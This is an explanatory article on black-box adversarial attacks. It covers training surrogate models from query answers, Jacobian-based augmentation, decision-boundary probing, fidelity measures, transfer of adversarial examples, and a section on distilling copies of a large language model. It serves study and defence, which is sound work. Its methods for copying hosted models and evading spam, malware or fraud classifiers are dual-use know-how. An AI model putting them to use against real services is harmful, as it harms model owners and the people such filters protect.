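# Surrogate Models and Decision-Boundary Probing in Black-Box Adversarial Attacks

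## What an attacker with only query access can see and want

In a black-box adversarial attack, the attacker makes a machine-learning model err without access to the model's internals or its training data. The attacker sends inputs, reads the answers, and uses them to find an input that the model will get wrong. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might label an email as spam or legitimate, or a photograph of a road sign as "stop" or "yield". Many classifiers run on a company's servers, where anyone with an account can query them over the internet.

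### What the attacker sees

The *target model* is the deployed model under attack. Its parameters, or weights, are the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns an input into an output. The attacker can't see the parameters or the training data and has only *query access*, the ability to send chosen inputs to the target model and read its outputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines the term slightly more broadly, also counting the "generations" of models that produce text or images.

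An attacker with only query access works in the black-box setting. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines a white-box attack as one in which the adversary knows the model's architecture and weights. With these, the adversary can compute the gradient, the rate at which the model's output changes with each input value, and tell directly which small changes push an input towards an error.

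Stealing the stored weights is different from a query attack. An intruder who copies the weight file from a server, or an employee who carries it out, gets white-box access to the model itself without making any queries, so query limits don't prevent the theft. Query attacks use only the answers that the operator intentionally provides, so they work even if the weight file is encrypted.

A black-box attacker usually knows more than the term suggests. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's 2018 survey of the field, points out that anyone who attacks a classifier of animals knows that it learned from pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels. In malware detection, this kind of background knowledge determines whether an attack can work. For example, if the detector classifies programs by their behaviour when they run, adding code that never runs won't change its output.

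How much an attacker learns from each query depends on what the interface returns. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists five levels of access: the most likely class alone, that class with its confidence score, the top few classes with their scores, the scores of all classes, and the logits, which are the raw numbers the model computes before rescaling them into probabilities. *Label-only access*, often called "hard-label" or "decision-based" in the literature, returns just the chosen class. *Score access* also returns probabilities or other confidence values. Suppose a road-sign classifier gives "stop" a probability of 0.97 for one photograph and 0.94 for a slightly altered copy. An attacker who sees the scores learns that the alteration helped, while one who sees only the labels gets "stop" both times and learns very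 little until the class changes.

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) held that attackers more often get labels than probabilities. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values. Both can be right, because those companies were selling predictions to customers who want to know how certain each one is, while a deployed spam filter only delivers or blocks a message.

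Queries also cost money. Tramèr and colleagues reported that Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000. The *query budget* is the number of queries an attacker can make before cost, a limit or detection stops the attack.

### Small changes and the decision boundary

An *adversarial example* is an input changed slightly, within a stated distance, so that the model misclassifies it. Papernot and colleagues show a photograph of a stop sign that their network labels "yield" after a change too faint for people to notice. If *f*(*x*) is the class that the target model gives to input *x*, the attacker looks for the smallest change *z* such that *f*(*x* + *z*) ≠ *f*(*x*). The attacker may accept any wrong class or need a particular one.

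"Smallest" requires a measure, and the literature mostly uses two. The l2 distance is the straight-line length of the change, √(*z*₁² + *z*₂² + …). The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. In an image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, changing one pixel by 0.10 gives a distance of 0.10 on both measures. Changing all four by 0.05 gives an l2 distance of √(4 × 0.05²) = 0.10 but an l-infinity distance of 0.05.

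For images of realistic size, l-infinity and l2 distance can rank changes in opposite order. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Shifting every value by 0.01 gives an l-infinity distance of 0.01 and an l2 distance of about 3.9, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 on both measures. A claim that a model withstands "small" changes therefore means little without a stated measure and limit.

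Neither measure matches human perception very well. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of shifting an image sideways by one pixel, which nobody notices but which produces a large l2 distance. Biggio and Roli argue that people also wrongly expect adversarial examples to be minimal. Someone trying to get a message past a filter does better to use the whole permitted distance and make the model as confident as possible in the wrong class than to stop just past the decision boundary. The minimal change instead measures how fragile the model is.

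The *decision boundary* is the set of inputs at which the model's chosen class changes. For example, a filter with only two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, might block a message whenever 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ is greater than 10. Its boundary is the straight line 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ = 10. The attacker's message is at (2, 3), where the sum is 18, so the filter blocks it. The shortest path to the boundary under l2 is perpendicular to the line, along the *boundary normal*, the direction in which the sum changes fastest. This path reaches the line at (1.04, 1.72), after a distance of 8/5 = 1.6. Under l-infinity, the smallest change that reaches the boundary lowers both features by 8/7, or about 1.14.

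An attacker with white-box access can read the numbers 3, 4 and 10 and do this calculation. With label-only access, the attacker sees only "blocked" or "delivered" for each point they try, and can't see the line itself.

### Fooling, copying and learning the parameters

An attacker may want to fool the target model, copy its capabilities, or learn its parameters. Writers often conflate these goals, partly because "model extraction" can mean either of the last two. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term both for replicating what a model does and for inferring its architecture and parameters.

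An attacker can fool a model without copying it. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) say that their adversary does not try to model the classifier perfectly and only wants good instances that the classifier misses. Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that this is much of a threat to a hosted service, since the errors affect only the attacker's own queries. That seems right for a photo-tagging service, but it is wrong for spam filters, malware detectors and fraud checks, where the attacker's goal is to get their own input misclassified.

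A thief wants the model's skill and is happy with a copy that is better than the original. Tramèr and colleagues describe a user who extracts a model to stop paying for each query. The usual method is a form of *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, which engineers also use for legitimate purposes.

Learning the model's exact parameters is the most demanding aim, and an attacker cannot achieve it through queries alone. Jagielski and colleagues explain why for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. A unit that computes 3 · ReLU(2*x*) and one that computes 1.5 · ReLU(4*x*) give the same result for every *x*, so an attacker cannot distinguish the weights 2 and 3 from the weights 4 and 1.5 by querying. The most an attacker can recover is some member of the family of networks that behave identically, whereas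 a stolen weight file would reveal the exact weights.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Jagielski and colleagues turned these aims into three standards for a copy. Let *f* be the target model and *g* the copy.

- *Task accuracy* is the probability that *g*(*x*) is the true class, for inputs from the task's own distribution.
- *Fidelity* is the probability that *g*(*x*) and *f*(*x*) are the same class, right or wrong, for inputs from a stated distribution.
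- *Functional equivalence* means that *g* and *f* give the same output on every possible input.

Functional equivalence implies 100% fidelity on any distribution, but 100% fidelity on one distribution does not guarantee functional equivalence. Nobody can check equivalence by trying every input, because there are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades.

In the invented example below, a filter and two copies of it classify ten messages as spam (S) or legitimate (L).

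| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | S | S | S | S | S | L | L | L | L | L | | |
| Target | S | L | S | S | L | S | L | L | S | L | 60% | |
| Copy A | S | S | S | L | S | L | L | L | L | L | 90% | 50% |
| Copy B | S | L | S | S | L | S | L | L | L | L | 70% | 90% |

Copy A is a much better filter than copy B, so a thief would take it. A spammer would prefer copy B because it lets through spam messages 2 and 5, as the target does. Copy A catches both, and its one mistake is on message 4, which the target blocks. Fidelity is therefore the measure that matters to an attacker looking for the target's errors.

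The gap in the table is wide only because the target is poor. If a target is right on 98% of inputs and a copy on 97%, they can disagree on at most 5%, so for good models and ordinary inputs accuracy and fidelity are nearly the same. But fidelity measured on clean test data can greatly overstate how closely a copy matches the target on the inputs an attacker uses. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing-image classifier with the target's exact training set-up, varying only the random choices made in training. Fidelity was 93.4% on normal test images, 67.1% on adversarial examples made with the target, and 60.2% on random noise. Even when a copy had the same random starting point and data order as the target, fidelity on the adversarial examples was only 73.6%.

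The attacker can tolerate some errors in the surrogate model. An altered input has to land on the wrong side of both the surrogate's decision boundary and the target's, but the surrogate can be wrong about much else.

### Two routes to an error

On the earlier graph, the attacker cannot see the line. The blocked message is still at (2, 3), and the attacker can query any other point.

One route is to build a *surrogate model*, a local stand-in trained on the target's outputs (Papernot and colleagues say "substitute"). The attacker queries points scattered over the sheet and fits a line to the results, say 3.2*x*₁ + 3.8*x*₂ = 10. The attacker knows this line's equation and can repeat the white-box calculation on it. The shortest step from (2, 3) to the surrogate's line is 1.57 long and ends slightly short of the target's line, so the filter still blocks the message. A step of 1.7 in the same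 direction crosses both lines. An adversarial example *transfers* when it is made on one model and also works against another.

The other route is to probe the target directly, without building a copy. The attacker starts from a message that the filter delivers, such as one at (3, 0). The filter's answer flips somewhere on the straight line between that message and the original at (2, 3), and the attacker locates the flip near (2.89, 0.33) by repeatedly querying midpoints. This point is 2.81 from the original message, well over the minimum of 1.6. The attacker then uses further queries to move along the unseen decision boundary towards the point nearest to (2, 3).

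An attacker who uses queries to train a surrogate can reuse it on any number of inputs, but the surrogate may differ from the target in the regions that matter for the attack. Probing the target's decision boundary directly takes new queries for each input, though the target's own responses confirm the result.

Papers classify these attacks differently. *Back in Black* (2021) separates transfer, score-based and decision-based attacks, and uses "decision-based" only for attacks that use labels without a surrogate. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) counts transfer attacks as one kind of decision-based attack. The categories can overlap because "transfer" refers to a method while "score-based" refers to what the interface returns, and an attacker can train a surrogate on either labels or scores.

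### From spam filters to hosted models

Research on evading classifiers predates deep learning. Biggio and Roli date it from 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers evade filters, assuming that the spammer knows the filter completely. A year later, Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption and let the adversary learn by querying the filter. They tested their method on two linear spam filters, which add up a weight for each word and compare the total with a threshold. More than half the time, it found a disguise within 17% of the lowest possible cost, using a median of 9,000 to 261,000 queries depending on the filter and the word list. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended evasion by queries to a broader family of classifiers, without reconstructing the boundary. Biggio, Roli and their co-workers then used gradients against nonlinear models and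 found that attacks made on a surrogate often worked on the target too. Szegedy and colleagues independently drew wide attention to the weakness of deep networks in 2014. In 2016 researchers turned to commercial platforms. Tramèr and colleagues extracted models from Amazon and BigML with between 650 and 4,013 queries, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested. Papernot and colleagues, using labels alone, trained surrogates whose adversarial examples fooled a model hosted by MetaMind 84.24% of the time, one at Amazon 96.19% and one at Google 88.94%. In both studies the researchers attacked models that they had set up in their own accounts. Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, which probes the target model directly, in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) and ran it against two image classifiers from the company Clarifai.

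## Training a surrogate from the target's answers

The attacker trains a surrogate model on inputs paired with the target's answers. They can generate inputs without querying the target, but each answer takes a query, so the hard part is choosing inputs whose answers are useful for training.

Random inputs are the easiest to generate, but the surrogate learned almost nothing from them when Papernot and colleagues tried Gaussian noise, in which every pixel takes a random value from a bell curve. They suspected that the noise failed because it is too unlike the inputs the target normally handles. Although a digit classifier has to assign a class even to a square of static, knowing that it labels the static an 8 reveals little about how it distinguishes an 8 from a 3. Real data is much more informative, but an attacker with tens of thousands of labelled digits could train a model on those and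 never query the target. The researchers wanted a method for an attacker who has only a hundred or so examples.

### Growing a training set from a few examples

Their algorithm works with label-only access and has five steps.

1. The attacker collects a small *seed set*, *S*₀, of inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit.
2. The attacker picks a type of model that suits the task. For images this is usually a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns.
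3. The attacker sends the inputs to the target and records the class it gives to each.
4. The attacker trains the surrogate *F* from scratch on the labelled set.
5. The attacker makes one new input from every input in the set and adds the new ones to it. This step is called *Jacobian-based augmentation*.

The attacker then repeats steps 3 to 5, querying only the new inputs each time. The formula for step 5 is

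*S*ᵨ₊₁ = { *x* + λ · sgn(*J*_F(*x*)[*Õ*(*x*)]) : *x* ∈ *S*ᵨ } ∪ *S*ᵨ

where ρ counts the rounds and *Õ*(*x*) is the class that the target gave to *x*. The Jacobian, *J*_F(*x*), is a table of how fast each of the surrogate's class outputs changes with each input value. The square brackets pick out the row for the class *Õ*(*x*), "sgn" keeps only the signs in that row, and λ is the size of the step.

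For example, suppose the target labels a four-pixel image with brightnesses 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 as a 3. Suppose also that the surrogate's output for "3" changes at rates of 0.8, −0.1, 0.3 and −2.0 as each pixel gets brighter. The signs are +, −, + and −, so with λ = 0.1 the new image has brightnesses 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8. The attacker computes this using only the surrogate, then queries the target once for the new image's label. If the label is not 3, the surrogate was wrong about that region, and the new label helps to correct it.

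The surrogate should match the target's decision boundary using few queries, and its accuracy on the task is secondary. It's a little odd, then, that a positive λ moves each input away from the surrogate's boundary, in the direction that makes the surrogate more confident of the class. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) found that surrogates matched the target better when the sign of λ flipped every few rounds. The earlier work's explanation was that repeated steps in one direction push pixels past the permitted range, where the attacker has to clip them. A negative step also moves inputs towards the surrogate's boundary, which seems at least as likely a reason.

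### How many queries the algorithm needs

Each round doubles the set, so *n* seeds become *n* · 2^ρ inputs after ρ rounds. With 100 seeds, the set grows to 6,400 inputs after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. Every set contains the one before it, so these figures are also the total number of queries.

*Reservoir sampling* stops the training set from doubling every round. After σ ordinary rounds, the attacker augments only κ inputs per round, chosen uniformly at random. With *n* seeds and ρ rounds in total, the attack takes *n* · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ) queries. For example, 100 seeds, three ordinary rounds and seven rounds of 400 inputs take 800 + 2,800 = 3,600 queries.

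Papernot and colleagues measured how much this saving reduces fidelity. They trained neural-network surrogates of five kinds of digit classifier and, after nine rounds, counted how often each surrogate agreed with its target on test images.

| Target | Plain doubling | Alternating sign | Alternating sign and reservoir sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.01% | 89.28% | 82.90% |
| Logistic regression | 82.17% | 89.16% | 83.33% |
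| Support vector machine | 79.68% | 83.79% | 77.22% |
| Nearest neighbours | 81.83% | 85.67% | 82.46% |
| Decision tree | 62.75% | 61.10% | 48.62% |

Reservoir sampling erased more than half of the alternating sign's gain on the neural network. The researchers concluded that the combination still beats plain doubling, but their figures support that for only three of the five targets. The decision tree was the hardest to copy. It classifies by a series of yes-or-no thresholds, and the researchers suggest that a surrogate with smoothly changing outputs fits those jumps badly.

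The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of queries. In one digit-classification experiment, support vector machine surrogates matched 79.80% of the labels from another support vector machine but only about 12% of those from a neural network, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

### The 2016 attacks on hosted models

The main experiment used MetaMind, a company that trained and hosted neural networks for its customers. Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. After 36 hours the service returned a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They never saw its architecture or parameters, and it answered queries with labels only.

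They built two surrogates. One started from 150 MNIST test images, which the target hadn't seen in training. The other started from 100 digits they wrote by hand on a laptop trackpad, to test whether the first surrogate worked because MNIST images resemble one another. Accuracy on the remaining test images rose as follows.

| Rounds of augmentation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
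| MNIST seeds | 24.86% | 41.37% | 65.38% | 74.86% | 80.36% | 79.18% | 81.20% |
| Trackpad seeds | 18.70% | 19.89% | 29.79% | 36.87% | 40.64% | 56.95% | 67.00% |

The figure of 6,400 queries fits the trackpad set. By the same rule, 150 seeds lead to 9,600 queries. The last two rounds made up three quarters of those 9,600 queries but added less than one percentage point of accuracy.

To attack the target, they altered all 10,000 test images with the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack that they ran on the surrogate:

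*x*\* = *x* + ε · sgn(∇ₓ*c*(*F*, *x*, *y*))

Here *c* measures the surrogate's error on an image *x* of class *y*, and ∇ₓ*c* is the rate at which that error changes with each pixel. Every pixel moves by ε in the direction that increases the error. With ε = 0.3, the target misclassified 84.24% of the images made using the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made using the second.

These rates include a few errors that the attack didn't cause, since the target misclassifies about 5% of unaltered images. The change is also large by later standards. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an l2 distance of up to 8.4. A person can still read the digit but can easily see that the image has been altered.

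Even so, the second result is striking, because that surrogate was a poor copy. It classified 67.00% of the test images correctly and the target about 95%, so the two agreed on at most about 72%. When the researchers attacked a traffic-sign classifier they had trained themselves, they also found that a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy produced adversarial examples that transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71.42% accuracy. They concluded that a surrogate's accuracy is not strongly correlated with its usefulness for attacks.

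In their own tests on digits, however, more accurate surrogates usually worked better, though a mediocre one could be good enough. They tried nine surrogate architectures against one local target. The most accurate, at 82.81%, fooled the target with 75.74% of its examples, while one with 71.25% accuracy did so with only 43.48%. Across all nine, the correlation between accuracy and success rate was 0.88. The spread in success rates also makes it hard to accept their view that architecture has a limited effect, although the gap narrowed in a further test with larger changes to the images.

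The researchers repeated the procedure on Amazon's and Google's services with 100 seeds and ε = 0.3. The targets were again digit classifiers that they had trained in their own accounts in 2016, with about 92% accuracy. Amazon's service returned probabilities, which the researchers discarded so that the attack used only labels. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each target misclassified.

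| Queries | Amazon, neural-network surrogate | Amazon, logistic-regression surrogate | Google, neural-network surrogate | Google, logistic-regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Logistic regression, which scores each class by a weighted sum of pixel values, did better than the neural network at 800 queries on both platforms. In Amazon's case, the likely reason is that its service also trained logistic regressions, according to the company's documentation. Google never disclosed its method. These were simple models on an easy task, so the query counts are closer to a minimum than to what an attacker would need for a modern image classifier.

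The researchers also attacked a local digit classifier that had been trained on adversarial examples to resist them. When the training examples used changes of 0.15, the fast gradient sign method with the target's own gradient fooled the classifier only 10.12% of the time at ε = 0.3, while examples made on a surrogate fooled it 38.54% of the time. The training had mostly flattened the gradient near ordinary images without making the model robust, a problem known as *gradient masking*. The surrogate still had a usable gradient. When the training used changes of 0.3, the success rate of the surrogate attack fell to 1.31%. An attacker with only query access can therefore do better than one who has the weights but relies on the target's own gradient, though not against a model that is robust to changes of that size.

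### Photographs, generated images and uncertain cases

Most later attacks start from a different supply of inputs. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) sorted 47 papers on copying image classifiers by whether the attacker has data from the target's own distribution, related images, unrelated images or no real images at all. The results are difficult to compare because the papers also differ in what the target returns and whether the attacker knows its architecture. No more than 11 papers share any one of the 24 possible combinations of these three factors, and a quarter of the combinations have no papers.

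A more useful comparison varies only the query images. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, attacked classifiers of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using only the labels the classifiers returned. They queried with CIFAR-10's own training images, with images from CINIC-10, which covers the same classes, and with images generated by Stable Diffusion. The table shows the fidelity of one surrogate, a ResNet-18 network, to their best target, which was 97.14% accurate.

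| Queries | Original data | Related photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.68% | 73.41% | 67.10% |
| 5,000 | 88.94% | 84.06% | 72.14% |
| 10,000 | 92.31% | 86.38% | 70.63% |
| 20,000 | 94.13% | 89.12% | 69.16% |
| 45,000 | 95.44% | 91.76% | 74.00% |

A surrogate trained on related photographs needs about four to five times as many queries as one trained on the original data to reach the same fidelity. Enough photographs of cats and lorries are easy to find, but finding enough medical scans or bank transactions could be a serious obstacle.

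Attackers can also train a surrogate on the target's answers to unrelated public images, as in Knockoff Nets, by Orekondy and colleagues, the best-known attack of this kind. One version uses reinforcement learning to pick the images that help the surrogate most. Correia-Silva and colleagues found that unrelated images sometimes gave better surrogates than related ones, but Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the unrelated images had a much larger query budget in that comparison. When the target returns only labels, its answer to an unrelated image carries little information. A vehicle classifier can only label a teapot as a vehicle, such as a car or a ship, whereas a full set of probabilities would at least show which vehicles the teapot resembles. Every paper in the review by Oliynyk and colleagues that compared the two kinds of access got better surrogates from probabilities.

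*Data-free extraction* trains the surrogate without real images. In one common design, a second network learns to generate inputs on which the surrogate's and target's outputs differ, and the surrogate then trains on those inputs. These attacks usually take millions of queries. At the 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries that Tramèr and colleagues reported, two million would cost $1,000. That is affordable, but so many queries from one customer would be conspicuous.

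The Stable Diffusion images in the table were a less demanding substitute. Oliynyk and colleagues generated them in advance, and they describe their attack as the first effective data-free one to use fewer queries than the target had training images. Fidelity fell by three points as the number of queries rose from 5,000 to 20,000, which they attribute to the generated images being too simple. The attack is also only loosely "data-free", because Stable Diffusion itself was trained on an enormous number of real pictures. Oliynyk and colleagues note in their survey that attacks in this category often bring in real data indirectly through a public generator.

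*Active learning* reduces the number of queries from any of these sources. The attacker gathers a large pool of unlabelled inputs and queries the target on those the current surrogate is least certain about. Suppose a surrogate with two classes gives one image probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, and another 0.99 and 0.01. If those probabilities are reliable, the target's label gives, on average, almost one bit of information for the first image and about 0.08 of a bit for the second. Active learning only chooses among existing inputs, and some attacks combine it with Papernot and colleagues' augmentation, which makes new ones.

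Earlier studies reported that active learning gave higher fidelity for the same number of queries, and Oliynyk and colleagues found that it could also improve their attack with generated images. But it can't add examples that are missing from the pool, and it makes no difference once the query budget covers the whole pool. It is also likely to help least at the start, when the surrogate's uncertainty estimates are unreliable.

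The largest reduction in queries in recent work may come from pre-training the surrogate, which requires no queries to the target. A ResNet-18 surrogate pre-trained on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs, reached 82.68% fidelity with 1,000 original images. A smaller network trained from scratch reached 48.16% with the same images and only 79.27% with 10,000. The networks also differ in design, so the gap can't be attributed to pre-training alone. Still, an attacker can now download a model that already recognises shapes and textures, and use queries only to learn how the target classifies them. The same experiments suggest choosing the surrogate's architecture to suit the amount and difficulty of the data rather than to match the target. With 1,000 queries, ResNet-18 outperformed the larger ResNet-34 even when the target was a ResNet-34.

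### What a high fidelity score leaves out

Fidelity mixes two kinds of agreement, on inputs that the target gets right and on inputs that it gets wrong. If *A* is the target's accuracy, *r* the rate of agreement on its correct answers and *w* the rate on its mistakes, then

fidelity = *A* · *r* + (1 − *A*) · *w*

For the best target, which classified 97.14% of the test images correctly, Oliynyk and colleagues report that a ResNet-34 surrogate trained on 45,000 original images reproduced 98.18% of the correct answers (*r*) and 51.40% of the mistakes (*w*). Its overall agreement with the target was therefore 0.9714 × 0.9818 + 0.0286 × 0.5140, or 96.84%. A surrogate with the same *r* that reproduced none of the mistakes would still have agreed with the target on 95.37% of the images. For another target, with the same architecture but no pre-training, the surrogate reproduced only 21.13% of the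 mistakes.

They conclude that a target's accuracy limits the fidelity of its copies, so better models are easier to copy. This is a good rule of thumb but not a strict limit. In one of their runs, a surrogate agreed with the weakest target on 91.95% of images, slightly more than that target's accuracy of 91.76%. Ordinary fidelity also gives very little information about the target's errors, and this matters more to someone who wants to fool the target.

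An attacker without data from the target's distribution may not be able to measure fidelity properly, because they have to test the surrogate on images like those they trained it on. Trained on 45,000 generated images, the surrogate in the table agreed with the target on 97.50% of other generated images but only 74.00% of real ones. With CINIC-10, whose images are harder, the attacker would have underestimated fidelity, since agreement was 83.48% on their own test images and 91.76% on CIFAR-10.

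Counting the adversarial examples that transfer is a more direct test of a surrogate's value for an attack, but the result depends heavily on how much the experimenter allows each input to change. In their survey, Oliynyk and colleagues found 12 papers that report transfer rates, but the maximum change ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, so nobody can rank surrogates from those rates.

### Surrogates of language models

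When the target is a language model, the attacker trains the surrogate on the target's written answers, a method called distillation. The attacker nearly always starts from a capable open model. Fidelity is harder to measure than with classifiers, because two answers can mean the same thing but share few words.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six ways of training such a surrogate. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model that they treated as if they could see only its text output. Each surrogate started as the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each method used 1,000 queries. They measured capability as average accuracy on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, and fidelity with BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by meaning and was rescaled so that unrelated texts score near zero. They also measured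 how much the surrogate repeated itself.

| Method | What the surrogate learns from | Capability | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The target's full answers | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | Only the final answer, cut out of the text | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| SODA | A preference for the target's answers over its own | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| LoRD | Repeated comparisons of its own attempts with the target's answers | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
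| GAD | A second model that tries to tell its answers from the target's | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |
| QEDKS | Full answers, including to generated follow-up questions | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |

Simple imitation of the target's full answers worked about as well as any more elaborate method. The most informative comparison is between SeqKD and Model Leeching, whose surrogates solved the tasks equally well. The Model Leeching surrogate was trained on little beyond bare answers, and its text did not resemble the target's. Capability and fidelity nearly coincide for accurate classifiers, but surrogates that generate text can be equally capable and still differ greatly in fidelity.

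The comparison ranks the methods but doesn't show how much the surrogates gained from the target's answers, because it leaves out the 8-billion-parameter model's score before any training. This omission matters a great deal when the starting model is already a competent assistant.

More queries didn't reliably help either. Liu and colleagues ran four of the methods with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. SeqKD's capability stayed level and SODA's rose slightly, but for both, fidelity dropped sharply at 10,000 and repetition got much worse. Model Leeching and QEDKS lost capability. In the image experiments with real photographs, by contrast, fidelity rose with every increase in the number of queries. In principle, ten times as many genuine answers shouldn't make a copy less faithful, so the training settings are probably partly responsible, and these results shouldn't be taken as evidence that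 large-scale copying fails.

The benchmark also doesn't test whether an adversarial prompt made on one of these surrogates would work on the 70-billion-parameter model. Papernot and colleagues showed that a rough copy of an image classifier was enough to craft inputs that caused errors in the target. Similar wording and similar test scores are weaker evidence that an attack will transfer, because a surrogate can have both and still fail on different inputs than the target does.

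## Why an attack on the surrogate also fools the target

An attacker trains a surrogate model in the hope that inputs that fool it will also fool the target. The usual explanation for why they do has three premises.

1. The surrogate and the target agree about the original input and others close to it.
2. At that input, the surrogate's gradient points in roughly the same direction as the target's.
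3. In that direction the two decision boundaries are about equally far away, so a step that is long enough to cross one also crosses the other.

The first premise is the easiest to satisfy. Experimenters often guarantee that it holds at the input itself by using only inputs that both models classify correctly. The other two premises are less likely to hold, and they fail for different reasons.

### How much of the attack carries over

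A model's *loss* on an input is a number that rises as its output moves away from the correct class. Let *g* be the gradient of the target's loss at the input *x*, and *ĝ* the gradient of the surrogate's. If the attacker changes the input by a small amount *δ*, the target's loss becomes approximately

ℓ(*x* + *δ*) ≈ ℓ(*x*) + *δ* · *g*

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. The attacker would like to move along *g* but only knows *ĝ*, so they take a step of l2 length ε in the surrogate's direction, *δ* = ε*ĝ*/‖*ĝ*‖, where ‖*ĝ*‖ is the length of *ĝ*. The target's loss then rises by about

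Δℓ ≈ ε · (*ĝ* · *g*)/‖*ĝ*‖ = ε · ‖*g*‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) give this derivation in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and call cos θ the *gradient alignment*. An attacker with the target's weights would step along *g* itself and raise the loss by ε‖*g*‖, so cos θ is the fraction of that increase an attacker gets by using the surrogate instead. If it is 1, the attacker loses nothing by using the surrogate. If it is 0, a small step has no effect on the target, and if it is negative, the step makes the target more confident of the right answer.

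The other factor, ‖*g*‖, depends only on the target. When the target's gradient is small, a short step raises its loss only slightly, however good the surrogate is. Demontis and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, shrank the target's gradients and made it harder to fool.

If the attacker instead uses the fast gradient sign method on the surrogate, the target's loss rises by about ε · Σ sgn(*ĝ*ᵢ)*g*ᵢ. Each term adds |*g*ᵢ| to the sum if the two signs match and subtracts it if they differ, so the surrogate only needs the right signs for the values that most affect the target's loss. Suppose the target's loss changes at rates of 0.5, −0.2, 0.3 and −2.0 with the brightness of four pixels. If the surrogate has the wrong sign for the first three pixels and the right one for the last, the attack still raises the loss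 by (2.0 − 1.0)ε, a third of the possible 3.0ε.

### A transfer that succeeds and one that fails

The spam filter from earlier blocks a message when 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ is greater than 10. Suppose there are equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail, with all spam at (2, 3), where the sum is 18, and all legitimate mail at (0, 1), where it is 4. The attacker takes a step of length 2 from (2, 3) in the direction that lowers the surrogate's sum fastest. The target's gradient has length 5, so its sum falls by 2 × 5 × cos θ, where cos θ is the alignment. The sum has to fall by at least 8 for the message to get through, so the attack transfers if the alignment is at least 0.8.

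| Surrogate | Blocks when | Correct on ordinary mail | Alignment | Message after the step | Target's sum | Target's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ > 9 | 100% | 0.96 | (0.4, 1.8) | 8.4 | Delivered |
| B | 5*x*₁ > 2 | 100% | 0.60 | (0, 3) | 12 | Blocked |
| C | 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂ > 3 | 50% | 1.00 | (0.8, 1.4) | 8 | Delivered |

Surrogates A and B agree with the target on every ordinary message, and the spam is exactly 1.6 from the boundary of each. The step fools both surrogates. But B uses only *x*₁, which is enough to separate ordinary spam from ordinary mail, so an attacker using B changes only the feature that matters less to the target. They would need a step of more than 1.6/0.6, or 2.67, to get this message past the target.

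Surrogate C blocks all the legitimate mail because its line is in the wrong place. But the line has the same slope as the target's, so the attack built on C works best of the three against the target, even though the altered message doesn't get past C itself.

### Do the gradients really line up?

Papernot and colleagues tested this by comparing the signs of their surrogates' gradients with those of the target's gradients on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. A chi-square test of whether the two sets of signs were independent gave scores from 61,403 to 88,813, compared with 596 for random signs. The signs agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the digit is, and agreement grew as the surrogate was trained. This is good evidence that the gradients are related, but the score is a poor predictor of how well attacks transfer. The surrogate with the lowest score transferred 75.74%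 of its adversarial examples, while the one with the highest transferred only 61.17%.

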